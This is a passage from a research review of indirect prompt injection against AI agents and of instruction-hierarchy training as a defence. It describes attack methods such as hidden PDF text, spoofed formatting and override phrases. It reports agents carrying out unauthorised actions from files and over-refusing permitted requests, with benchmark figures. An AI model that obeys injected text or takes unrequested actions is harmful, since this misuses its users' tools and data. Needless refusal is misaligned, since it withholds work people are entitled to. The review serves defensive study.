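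If that reasoning is accurate, the model correctly identified the speaker and obeyed anyway, so role confusion can't explain those cases. It would also fit the view that task rewards cause compliance, since a model trained against many automatic checkers might learn to look for what they reward. But the write-up doesn't report how often the model reasoned about a grader, and a model's stated reasons may not be what drove its behaviour. A meaningless code word also looks like a test. The same model issued refunds in four of nine trials without a code word, but the write-up doesn't report its reasoning in those trials.

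### Requests that look like part of the job

Additive requests may succeed for the simpler reason that they don't conflict with the user's instructions. If a model has learned to put the user first when instructions conflict, that rule doesn't apply when a document only asks for something extra. Rewards for finishing tasks would then play no special part. Both explanations predict the gap between 88.5% and 34.4%, so the gap can't show which is right.

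The two accounts differ on requests that ask an agent to do something in addition to its task but unrelated to it. Agents should follow these requests too if the absence of conflict with the task is enough to make them comply, but they should mostly not follow them if they comply because a request looks like a step in the job.

A small demonstration favours the second account. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz as a PDF and asked each for a complete worked answer sheet. The printed page had five problems and an optional challenge. In one version, the file also contained text that people couldn't see on the page but software could extract, including a sixth problem, a request to identify the model answering, a request involving a cryptographic signature and a phrase from *The Shining*.

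Both assistants solved the sixth problem correctly, and neither visibly acted on the other requests. Claude noted that the problem wasn't on the printed page and said it was included for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes addressed to AI as content, not instructions, but solved the problem anyway.

An assistant could have followed all of these hidden requests while finishing the quiz, but only the one that resembled the assignment worked. Howard ran each assistant once on each version, so the result is only an illustration. Solving the problem also may not have been a mistake, because the user had asked for complete answers to the attached quiz and the problem was in the file.

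A much larger study points the same way. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of injection on seven recent models. The first kind, taken from existing collections, asked for something unrelated to the user's question, such as a note praising a brand of hardware. The second asked for a wrong answer to that question. For example, when the user asked what the adrenal gland produces and the document named two hormones, the injection told the model to name only one.

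With a single attempt, the unrelated injections succeeded between 0.1% and 6.0% of the time, depending on the model. Requests for a wrong answer succeeded more often on every model, between 3.7% and 27.1% of the time. If only conflict with the user's task mattered, requests for a wrong answer would have succeeded less often, because they directly oppose what the user wants, while many of the unrelated requests just asked for something extra.

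Other differences between the two sets could explain some of this. Developers may have trained their models against injections like those in the existing collections. A wrong answer is also easier to mistake for information, so a model might have believed the document without following an instruction in it. Gong and colleagues didn't design the comparison to isolate the effect of relevance, and they note that it doesn't show whether an attacker with a fixed goal would do better by making a request look relevant.

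### Rewarding agents for tasks they find in files

The most direct test would change the reward an agent gets for completing tasks and measure how often it follows injected instructions before and after. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on OpenClaw, a personal agent that can learn from its user's feedback.

In the learning phase, the user asked the agent to read a file or message and complete the task described in it. The user thanked the agent if it did everything requested and otherwise said what was missing. In the test phase, the agent received new content with a similar request at the end, but the user asked only for a report or summary. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the extra request, for instance by creating a file or adding someone to a chat channel.

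Some agents went through 64 rounds of reinforcement learning, in which a copy of the original model scored each step based on what followed it, such as the user's thanks. For the others, the model stayed unchanged, and GPT-5.2 read 12 of the conversations and wrote reusable advice, called skills, for the agent's instructions. The researchers repeated the experiment with the learning examples in three different orders.

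| Learning method and model | Attack success before | After learning, in each of three orders |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, Qwen3.8-27B | 1.2% | 18.5%, 1.8%, 7.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, GPT-OSS-120B | 7.2% | 46.5%, 18.0%, 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, Inkling-Small | 3.0% | 6.0%, 8.0%, 9.5% |
| Written skills, Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% | 19.2%, 39.0%, 68.0% |
| Written skills, GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7% | 53.5%, 9.0%, 25.8% |
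| Written skills, GPT-OSS-20B | 11.0% | 38.5%, 34.0%, 50.5% |
| Written skills, Inkling-Small | 2.2% | 16.2%, 16.7%, 39.2% |

The average rate rose in all 21 comparisons. But the paper's main results come from the first order, which makes reinforcement learning look more harmful than the other two. For GPT-OSS-120B, the increase was 39.3 percentage points in the first order, 10.8 in the second and 0.8 in the third. Results also varied widely between tasks. In the first order, Qwen3.8-27B went from never sending an injected chat message to sending it 77.5% of the time, while its rate on two of the other four tasks stayed at zero.

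The low rates before learning also bear on the rival explanation, because they show that a lack of conflict was not enough to make these agents comply. Every injection was a request in ordinary language to do something in addition to the assigned task, yet the original agents followed only 1 to 11% of them.

A set of controls, run only with written skills and only on one model and task, shows which feedback made the difference.

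| Learning conversations | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| Praise for carrying out the task in the file | 35.8% |
| Criticism for carrying it out | 0.0% |
| Praise for reading files that contain no task | 0.0% |
| Praise for carrying out tasks, plus praise for reading files that contain no task | 35.0% |
| Praise for carrying out tasks, plus praise for leaving a task alone when the user asked only for a reading | 5.8% |

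Praise for finished work did not by itself raise the rate, which stayed at zero when the agent was praised for reading ordinary files. The rate rose only when the agent was praised for carrying out tasks in files, and it fell again when other examples showed the agent when to leave such tasks alone. Wang and colleagues call this mistake *authorization conflation*, meaning that the agent learns to carry out the task in the content but loses the condition that the user must have asked for it. One of the written skills told the agent to "execute each instruction exactly once" when a file contains embedded instructions. Four of the 60 sets of skills included advice to ask the user first, and agents with those sets never carried out an injected task.

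The controls therefore support a narrower claim than the one that opened this section. Rewards for completion seem to make agents comply with hidden instructions when the completed tasks come from files and nothing in training shows the agent that permission matters. This is close to the second explanation, in which models never learn whose instructions count. The two views differ mainly in whether that lesson is missing from the examples or from the rewards.

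Measuring only completed work can also hide unauthorised actions. On one task, giving GPT-OSS-20B written skills raised the share of conversations in which it delivered the summary the user wanted from 44.2% to 97.5%. With the skills, it also added an unauthorised colleague to a channel in 62.5% of conversations.

The experiment doesn't show whether ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks has the same effect, because its learning phase consisted entirely of requests to act on what a file said. Researchers could test this by training three copies of one model on the same varied set of agent tasks, with no planted requests. All three would be rewarded for completing tasks, but the second would also be penalised for unnecessary actions, and the third would also get partial credit for justified questions. Researchers would then test each copy on the same additive and conflicting injections.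 They would need to repeat the training several times, because the order of examples mattered so much, and check that each copy could make the injected tool calls when a user asked for them. They would also have to count the authorised steps each copy skipped, in case a penalty for extra actions made it too cautious. If rewards for completion are a cause, the first copy should follow more additive requests than the second, but the difference should be much smaller for requests that mean abandoning the task.

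## Whether more capable models comply more or less

All four explanations concern how developers train models, so they don't settle whether the problem will shrink anyway as models improve. Models that are better at following instructions may also follow more of the instructions they find in emails and web pages. Alternatively, models that understand their situation better may recognise that those instructions come from someone with no authority over them, and ignore them.

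Both could be partly right. More capable models surely succeed more often when they try to carry out an embedded request, so the disagreement is about how often they try.

### Evidence that larger models comply more

Zverev and colleagues found that weaker models often scored higher at separating instructions from data than stronger models in the same family. Without an added prompt, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, Gemma-2B beat Gemma-7B, and Llama-2 beat Llama-3 (44.3% to 30.8%). They suggest that small models struggle to do two tasks at once, while larger ones can classify a text and also answer a question at the end of it. They doubt that bigger models and more training data will solve the problem.

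The separation score removes some of this effect because it counts only tests in which a model could answer the stray question alongside its main task. Llama-2 and Llama-3 did this about equally often (83.3% and 86.0%), so this ability probably explains little of the gap between them. They also belong to different generations, as do GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their training changed along with their capability. Only the two Gemma models differ mainly in size, and they answered fewer than half of the questions even when they were supposed to.

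The models' ranking can also depend on the prompt. When a prompt specified which text to obey, GPT-4 moved ahead of GPT-3.5 but stayed behind the smaller Gemma and the older Llama.

*Self-Study Reconsidered* reports the steepest rise in compliance as models get larger. It studied models that generate training data for other models by writing questions and answers about documents. The researchers inserted a short instruction in the middle of each passage, and another model judged whether the answer followed that instruction or the assigned task. When an inserted rule against summaries conflicted with the assigned task, Qwen3 followed the rule 26% of the time at 1.7 billion parameters, 74% at 4 billion and 95% at 32 billion.

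*Self-Study Reconsidered* found this pattern only where the inserted rule directly opposed the task. All six models obeyed at least 93% of the time when the rule was to include a certain phrase somewhere in the answer. When the rule was to reply with the phrase and nothing else, the two larger Qwen3 models almost always obeyed. Qwen3-1.7B obeyed only 62% of the time because it tended to put the phrase before its normal answer. Compliance with a rule to answer in JSON ranged from 30.6% to 97.8%, with no steady trend by size.

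Even the smallest model readily followed additive requests, and capability mattered mostly for requests that required abandoning the task. The smallest Qwen3 kept to its task mainly because it couldn't follow such requests, so the rise from 26% to 95% is weak evidence that larger models are more willing to follow instructions hidden in data.

### Current commercial models on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, places an agent in a simulated bank, office workspace, travel service or Slack channel and gives it tools to act there. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, and the attacker's text appears in the output of a tool. In a banking test, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill, and the file containing the bill might also include an instruction to transfer money to someone else. The benchmark checks separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether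 it did what the attacker wanted.

*Render Before Reading* tried seven fixed styles of injection on ten commercial and open models. These are the results with ordinary text, before the defence of converting tool outputs to images:

| Model | Attack success rate | User's tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 92.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 70.5% |
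| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 71.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 32.3% | 87.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 60.8% | 88.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.1% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 63.8% |

The two models that completed the most tasks were also the two most robust, which fits the second prediction. (The percentages fit a total of 130 attacks per model, which would mean GPT-5.5 followed one.) But the pattern doesn't hold among the other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed far fewer tasks than Qwen3.6-plus and was about 40 times less likely to follow an injection. Across all ten models, the correlation between the two columns is only about −0.1. The second column is an imperfect measure of ability, because following an injection may cause an agent to fail the user's task, but that should have made the correlation more strongly negative.

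A model's developer predicts its robustness better than its ability does. Both Claude models were at or below 1.5%, and both Gemini models were above 80%. Developers differ in their data and architectures as well as in how they train against injections, so these results alone don't identify the cause. AgentDojo is public, so any developer could also have trained its models on similar attacks.

Adjusting attacks to particular models or defences changed the results a great deal. The same team replayed its pool of automated and human attacks, which included 144 hours of work by seven experts, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It counted a case as compromised if any attack worked.

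| Model | Fixed attacks, all tasks | Pooled attacks, banking tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 19.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 100.0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly all of the fixed attacks but almost none of the unfamiliar ones, so its low rate on the first set was a poor guide to its performance on the second. The two flagships did much better than the small models from the same companies. This is some of the best evidence for the second prediction, because it suggests that the flagships' resistance extends beyond familiar wording. However, the flagships are also newer, so they may have been trained better too. Each attack method also directly targeted only four of the six models, so some may have faced fewer attacks designed for them.

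### Figures from the developers

Attacks succeed even less often against later models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported that robustness to indirect injection had risen from 96.23% to 99.79% in internal tests, so the failure rate fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI attributes this progress to adversarial training, in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red looks for injections that work and the model learns to resist them while completing legitimate tasks. The internal tests also use GPT-Red, so they partly measure how well Astra resists the kind of attacker it trained against.

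An outside test showed a smaller improvement. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, tried 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for a version of Astra with safeguards enabled and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

The number of attempts is part of the reason why this figure is so much higher than 0.21%. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

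$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.0021$ and $k = 15$, this gives 3.1%. The remaining difference could come from harder attacks or from scenarios that vary widely in difficulty.

OpenAI also gave agents access to a simulated message board full of instructions to do things such as disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra's resistance may therefore extend beyond GPT-Red's attacks, although the card attributes it to several changes in training, including examples of how to recognise injections.

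For the smaller GPT-6 models, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna, but it takes these figures secondhand from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card. If the figures are right and the tests are the same, Astra is the most robust of the three and Luna the least, but the lower scores could just as easily reflect less training against attacks as less capability.

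Anthropic's results improve less evenly. The company reports that Sonnet 5 is more robust to injections than Sonnet 4.6. It also reports that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack rate so far on a Gray Swan benchmark, but was "broadly comparable" to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in Anthropic's wider tests of attacks on agents.

A single model's compliance rate can also vary widely with the setting, with no change in its size, ability or training. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 system card that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards lowered the second figure to 57.1%. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of 200 would almost certainly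 have succeeded, so every attempt must have failed in some scenarios while attempts succeeded often in others.

A model that resists one style of attack may not resist another. Fisher, who ran the informal experiment with code words and refunds described earlier, found that Claude Opus 5 never obeyed a plain instruction in a tool result to drop the user's question. When the instruction was wrapped in imitation formatting, the model complied up to 83% of the time. Each version had only six trials, but the result agrees with Edelman and colleagues' role-spoofing tests, in which the same model obeyed unescaped tool outputs as readily as real users.

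### Size, general ability or specific training

A flagship is usually larger, newer and more capable than the small model sold alongside it, and its developer may have trained it more to resist attacks. Comparing models from one developer and generation removes some of these differences. OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of the commercial models below, so their order follows the product names. The Gemma figures are the share of answerable SEP probes that the model followed when the probes appeared in the data.

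| Models, smaller → larger | Test | Compliance, smaller → larger |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B → 32B | Inserted rule against summaries | 26% → 95% |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B → 9B | Tool-call request in a document | 26.2% → 69.0% |
| Gemma, 2B → 7B | SEP probes | 26.8% → 43.1% |
| GPT-5.4, nano → mini | AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 14.6% → 29.2% |
| gpt-oss, 20B → 120B | Fisher's trials | 88.9% → 88.9% |
| Gemini 3.1, Flash Lite → Pro | AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 90.0% → 83.1% |
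| InternVL3.5, 1B → 38B | Tool-call request in a document | 90.5% → 57.1% |
| Nemotron 3, Nano → Ultra | Fisher's trials | 94% → 34% |

Compliance rose with model size in four of the families, stayed level in one and fell in three. The largest fall, in Nemotron 3, also has the clearest explanation other than size, since NVIDIA used a specialist teacher to train Ultra against injections. Fisher similarly concluded that companies put more effort into protecting their flagship models.

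Some of the increases probably reflect greater skill, as in Qwen3, and the smallest Qwen3.5 may have had trouble producing a working tool call. Lack of skill is a less likely explanation for GPT-5.4 nano's lower rate. In the document test from *Render Before Reading*, nano and mini both answered nearly all of the user's questions correctly, but nano made the attacker's tool call in 14.3% of trials and mini in 75.0%.

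Between developers, size predicts even less. In Fisher's trials, a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters resisted all 90 injections and still answered every user's question. Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, followed 80 of 90. (It uses only part of its parameters for any one token, so the difference in working size is smaller than it looks.)

None of these comparisons holds training exactly constant, since developers may adjust the training method for each size, and small models often learn partly by imitating larger ones. Changing the training of a single model provides better evidence. OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini on conflicts between sources of instructions, and its score on conflicts between developer and user rose from 83% to 95%. Greater general ability can't explain the improvement, because the model's score stayed at 83% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions,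 and rose only from 93% to 94% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. But this test concerned users who contradict developers, which is a different problem from instructions in third-party content.

An experiment by Zverev and colleagues is closer to that problem. They used direct preference optimisation to fine-tune seven open models, rewarding responses that ignored stray requests in the data. The models' separation scores had differed by up to 60 points before fine-tuning, but afterwards all were between 93.3% and 98.4%. The two Gemma models, previously 16 points apart, scored 95.0% and 96.4%. Training the models in what to ignore removed nearly all of the difference between sizes and families. But it also caused the loss of utility mentioned earlier, and the stray requests in the test were simple questions that no attacker had tried to improve.

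Specific training is therefore the best explanation for the differences among commercial models, although most developers publish too little about their training to confirm this. General ability may still affect how well such training works. The largest model in Zverev and colleagues' experiment had only about 8 billion parameters, so the experiment can't show whether a flagship model would learn more from the same examples or apply what it learned better to new attacks.

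## Training models to rank instructions by their source

In April 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI published a method for training a model to rank instructions by their source. It ranks the system message first, the user's messages second, the model's own outputs third and tool outputs last. The model should ignore a lower-ranked instruction that doesn't fit the higher-ranked ones, or refuse if it can't continue without following that instruction.

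### Two kinds of training example

For instructions that fit, the team used a method it calls *context synthesis*:

1. A language model writes a request with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish.
2. It splits the request into "write a poem", "use spanish" and "use 20 lines".
3. The pieces go to different levels. The system message might ask for a poem, for example, and the user for Spanish and 20 lines.
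4. The model trains on the response it would have given if the whole request had been in the system message.

A model that ignored the user here would write a poem of the wrong length in the wrong language, and training would penalise it. These examples therefore discourage the shortcut of never obeying anyone ranked below the developer.

The team used *context ignorance* for instructions that don't fit with higher-ranked ones, training the model to answer as if it had never seen them. For example, if a system message bans legal advice and the user tries to trick the model into giving some, the training target is an answer that follows the ban, or a refusal if no such answer makes sense.

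Tasks that process a given text need a variation on this. In one example, the system message asks for the main verbs in some sentences. The user's text has two sentences, one stating that the model is now a greeting bot and one telling it to output a certain greeting and nothing else. The correct response is "are, output", the main verbs of those sentences. The model can't respond as if it had never seen the text, because it has to read the instruction to find the verb, but it must not carry the instruction out.

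To produce such answers, the researchers gave a model an extra system message telling it to treat any instructions in the text as part of the data. They then used GPT-4 to find the cases where the injection had worked anyway, and discarded them. They trained the final model on the remaining answers without the extra message, so that it would learn to treat such instructions as data by default.

For indirect injections, the team started with existing examples of a model browsing the web. It used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to confuse the target model by inserting instructions into the search results. It then trained the target model on the original answers, from before the insertions.

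For this part of the recipe, Wallace and colleagues made the simplifying assumption that every instruction in a tool output is illegitimate, although their own definition counts the "Click here" next to a basketball score as one to follow. They list this as something to refine in later versions. In the case of Daniel's email, training on the original answer would also teach the model to leave his request for a confirmation out of the summary, though the owner of the inbox would probably want to know about it.

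### Gains and over-refusal in 2024

The team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples mixed with ordinary ones, and trained a comparison model on the ordinary ones alone. The two models did about equally well on general tests of knowledge and language. The hierarchy training improved robustness on all the main tests. The largest gain, 63%, was against attempts to extract the system message.

Wallace and colleagues deliberately trained the model without examples of jailbreaks, attempts to extract passwords, or injections through tools other than the browser. Robustness to these attacks still rose by up to 34%, so the model had learned something broader than a list of known attacks. They also tried describing the ranking in the system message, which helped much less than training.

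Over-refusal got worse on two tests. One used harmless questions about the system message, such as whether the model had a browser. The other used permitted requests wrapped in text that looked like a jailbreak. Wallace and colleagues had designed both tests to be difficult and didn't expect a noticeable effect in ordinary use. But their over-refusal tests covered what users and developers write. None contained a tool output with an instruction the model should follow, so the tests couldn't have shown the downside of treating all such instructions as illegitimate.

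### Grading with a program

OpenAI returned to the problem in March 2026 with a dataset for reinforcement learning. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes three difficulties in training a model to follow an instruction hierarchy. A model may rank the instructions correctly but still fail because the task is too hard. Conflicts between instructions can be so subtle that a language model acting as judge gives the wrong reward, and the model in training can exploit these errors. A model can also earn high rewards through shortcuts, such as refusing whenever it sees a password.

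They define the right behaviour with sets of responses. The set $A$ of acceptable responses starts out containing every possible response. Working down from the system message, they narrow $A$ at each level to the responses that also satisfy that level's instructions, which form the set $S$:

$$A \leftarrow A \cap S \quad \text{unless } A \cap S = \varnothing.$$

If narrowing would leave no responses at all, they skip the level and keep $A$ as it was.

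Suppose the system message requires valid JSON, the developer wants the word "kiwi" included, and the user wants plain prose. A JSON response containing "kiwi" satisfies the first two instructions, but it can't also be plain prose, so the model disregards the user's instruction.

The tasks are easy apart from the conflict, and a short Python program can grade each one.

| Task family | Example |
|---|---|
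| One constraint | Include a certain word, or never reveal a PIN |
| Several constraints | Two to six such rules at once |
| Depends on the input | Find the latest city name in a message and output it in a fixed format |
| Against over-refusal | The password is "harmony" and isn't confidential, so refusing to give it is a failure |

A language model wrote the higher-ranked instructions and the grading programs, along with sample responses that should pass or fail. The team kept only tasks whose program sorted the samples correctly, then reviewed them by hand. The lower-ranked message was left blank until training, when an attacker model wrote one and revised it, within a fixed number of attempts, based on whether it made the current version of the model being trained fail. The model being trained answered the final message several times, and the program's scores became its rewards. The attacker's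 parameters never changed, but it had to find harder attacks as its target improved.

The trained model was GPT-5 Mini. Its gains on conflicts between developer and user came up earlier, and these are some of the other results:

| Test (higher is better) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 robustness tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| Injections, internal test | 44% | 100% |
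| Injections, CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Following permitted requests in TensorTrust, a password game | 91% | 90% |
| Chat responses preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |
| Score for response style | 46% | 40% |

The perfect score on the internal injection test probably overstates the protection against injections in general, because the test's attacks were fixed in advance and the gain on CyberSecEval 2, a public set of security tests, was only 3 points. The score is still striking, since the training tasks were about words, formats and secrets, while many of the test's attacks were attempts to make an agent send malicious emails.

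Guo and colleagues also tested the model against people who could adapt their attacks. They hired 127 remote workers and, for each combination of model and task, offered a bounty (usually $510) to be split among everyone who succeeded. The workers beat the original model in 36.2% of their assignments and the trained one in 11.7%, although they made more attempts against the trained one (52 on average, compared with 33). An attacker model trained against the finished GPT-5 Mini also succeeded more often as its training continued.

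Refusals can inflate measured robustness, so researchers who compare models on robustness alone may pick the worse one. In one comparison, training without the tasks that discourage over-refusal raised average robustness slightly, to 95.7%. But the score for following permitted requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness in safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

### Five levels instead of three

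Real products often have more sources of instructions than the 2024 recipe ranked. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, used five levels: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and data or tool outputs. They trained and tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on conflicts between all ten pairs of levels.

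One study marked each level of the instruction ranking with its own start and end tokens, and added a learned embedding to every token to show its level. It then trained the model with DPO on about 8,700 examples. When instructions conflicted, the preferred response followed the higher level and the rejected response followed the lower one. About 2,000 harmless examples taught the model not to refuse everything.

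Standard DPO treats all conflicts as equally serious. Bolliger and Jäger wanted a tool output that overrides the platform's rules to count as worse than one that overrides the user. With the levels numbered from 0 to 4, let $i$ be the level that should prevail and $j$ the lower-ranked one. The loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta r - \delta(i,j)\big), \qquad \delta(i,j) = \alpha\,(j-i)(4-i),$$

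where $\Delta r$ measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one. A larger margin $\delta$ keeps the loss high until the model separates the two responses more strongly. With their setting of $\alpha = 0.3$, an instruction in a tool output gets a margin of 4.8 against the platform's rules, 2.7 against the developer, 1.2 against the user's settings and only 0.3 against the user's message. The typical indirect injection, which diverts an agent from what its user asked, therefore gets the smallest margin of all.

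The researchers compared this schedule with standard DPO and with a simpler margin, $\delta = \alpha(j-i)$, that depends only on the distance between levels.

| Version | Conflicts resolved correctly | Same conflicts in plain text | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.5% | 66.0% | 4.4% |
| Standard DPO | 81.4% | 79.0% | 12.0% |
| Margin from distance | 71.9% | 84.3% | 2.4% |
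| Margin from distance and rank | 83.8% | 79.3% | 5.7% |
| Margin from distance, no level embeddings | 67.7% | 81.0% | 57.6% |

The rise from 24.5% to 83.8% overstates how much the model learned about ranking instructions. The original model didn't respond to about half of the conflict prompts, probably because it had never seen the new tokens. When the researchers rewrote the same conflicts as plain text, the original model resolved 66.0% correctly and the best trained version resolved 79.3%, so a better estimate of the improvement is about 13 points.

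The method's advantage over standard DPO in resolving conflicts was also small (2.4 points), though it over-refused about half as often. Each version was trained only once, so the small advantage in resolving conflicts could be chance. The best version was right in 97.5% of conflicts between the top and bottom levels but in only 71.9% of those between neighbouring levels, such as the user and a tool. Bolliger and Jäger excluded agents that take real actions and didn't try attacks adapted to their method.

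### Where the process breaks down

All of these tests score the final response, which doesn't show why a model went wrong. Models that write out their reasoning make it possible to look further. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, divide failures into three kinds:

- **Identification:** the reasoning leaves out or misstates an instruction that should have counted.
- **Conflict resolution:** the reasoning includes the relevant instructions but ranks them wrongly, misses the conflict, or gets an instruction's source wrong.
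- **Realisation:** the reasoning reaches the right decision, but the response violates it.

The researchers took conflicts between system and user instructions from an existing benchmark and inserted zero, four or eight rounds of harmless conversation between the two instructions. A program checked each response. When a response failed, a language model read the reasoning and recorded the first stage that had gone wrong. The tests covered three models and, at each conversation length, used 541 conflicts about output rules and 1,860 about safety.

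Longer conversations generally led to more failures. On output rules, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's failures were mostly wrong rankings when the instructions were close together, but as the conversation grew, it increasingly failed to mention the system's rule at all. On safety conflicts, Qwen's failures were mainly wrong rankings, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's were mainly failures of realisation.

In one realisation failure, the system message contained a secret access code and an instruction not to reveal it. The user asked for pseudocode describing the system's instructions. The model noted in its reasoning that the response must not contain the code, but then included it in the pseudocode. More training on ranking sources would be unlikely to fix this, since the model had already ranked them correctly.

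A separate test suggests that when a model seems to forget a rule, it has often just failed to apply it. The system message told Gemma-4-31B-IT to respond only in English, and the user later asked for French. The model stuck to English 61.7% of the time when one round of conversation separated the two instructions, but never when eight rounds did. Yet when the researchers asked it directly whether the latest message conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, it almost always answered correctly, even in the longer conversations.

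Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge that written reasoning is an imperfect record of what a model computes. Their categories also don't match the explanations for why models follow embedded requests, because mistaking a web page's words for the user's and knowing the source but giving it too much authority would both count as failures of conflict resolution. They also studied conflicts between system and user instructions, so their diagnosis doesn't show which kind of failure is most common when the instruction comes from a tool.

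### Lowest rank or no authority

Ranking instructions by source resolves conflicts between them, but a request that only adds a task doesn't create a conflict. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email that contains a request for confirmation. The model can write the summary and send the confirmation, so the set rule from *IH-Challenge*, taken literally, requires it to do both. In Daniel's case, the client's explicit ban on following requests in emails would prevent this, but few developers will think to ban every unwanted extra action.

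One solution is to count unrelated requests as conflicts, as Wallace and colleagues do. Kariyappa and Suh add an implicit requirement that an agent take only actions the higher-ranked parties have authorised.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. The October 27, 2025 version ranks OpenAI's fixed rules first, followed by system messages, developers, users and a set of adjustable guidelines (OpenAI, 2025). Tool outputs, attached files and quoted text come last and have no authority by default. The model should treat instructions in them as information unless someone with authority has delegated some to them.

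Delegation can be implicit. A user who asks a coding assistant to build a feature presumably wants it to follow the project's README file. For instructions in tool outputs, the model should do one of four things:

- ignore them if they are clearly unrelated to the task
- follow them if they are clearly intended and low risk
- ask first if they might be intended but could have serious side effects
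- otherwise make its best guess and clearly tell the user that it did so.

The model should also consider where the text came from. An instruction file in the current project deserves more trust than a text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none.

Delegated authority has limits too. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on a page of the company's internal wiki, but an attacker has edited the page to include instructions to switch off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. The model should point this out and ask for confirmation, even though the user told it to follow the page. A fixed ranking of roles can't produce that response, because the attacker's instructions and the legitimate ones arrive through the same tool.

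Under these rules, the assistant should mention Daniel's request and let the owner decide what to do about it. The owner asked only for a summary, and OpenAI lists sending an email among the side effects a model should minimize.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it has an updated chain of command. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that a new section covers how models should use memories, earlier conversations and context from tools. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. OpenAI still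 says that its released models don't fully follow the document.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith name three kinds of "principals" for Claude to help: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users. The sender of an email isn't a principal unless they are also one of these three, which implies that an email has no authority of its own. Askell and Carlsmith distinguish helpfulness from "naive instruction-following" and generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every case. They concede that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate. That is a disadvantage for training like OpenAI's, in which a short program has to check whether each response was right.

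### What the results imply about the causes

Training can fix a problem without showing what caused it, especially when it changes the examples, the rewards and the cues to a text's source all at once. Some of the details give better evidence about the cause.

A model can learn exceptions to the habit of obeying any text it reads, though the habit may still start with instruction tuning. If models obeyed text indiscriminately, as the first explanation holds, they should become safer only by also following fewer legitimate instructions. GPT-5 Mini shows some of this trade-off between safety and compliance when its training lacks examples against over-refusal. With those examples, it followed far more permitted requests and lost only 1.6 points of robustness.

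The second explanation, that models never learn whose instructions count, fits the evidence best. Wallace and colleagues got much better results by training GPT-3.5 to follow a ranking of instruction sources than by describing the ranking to it, which suggests that the model lacked practice as well as information. The training also helped with tools and attacks that were not in the training data.

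But a model could get many of the same gains by becoming suspicious of text that looks like an attack. The extra refusals of harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks suggest this, as does an experiment by Wang, Jiang and colleagues in which a model with similar training refused almost equally often whether an exception came from the user or the developer. The over-refusal tasks in *IH-Challenge* only partly address this problem. They change the higher-ranked rule, for instance by declaring a password public, and check that the model's response reflects the change, but they don't test whether the model gives the same sentence more authority when it comes from a developer instead of a user.

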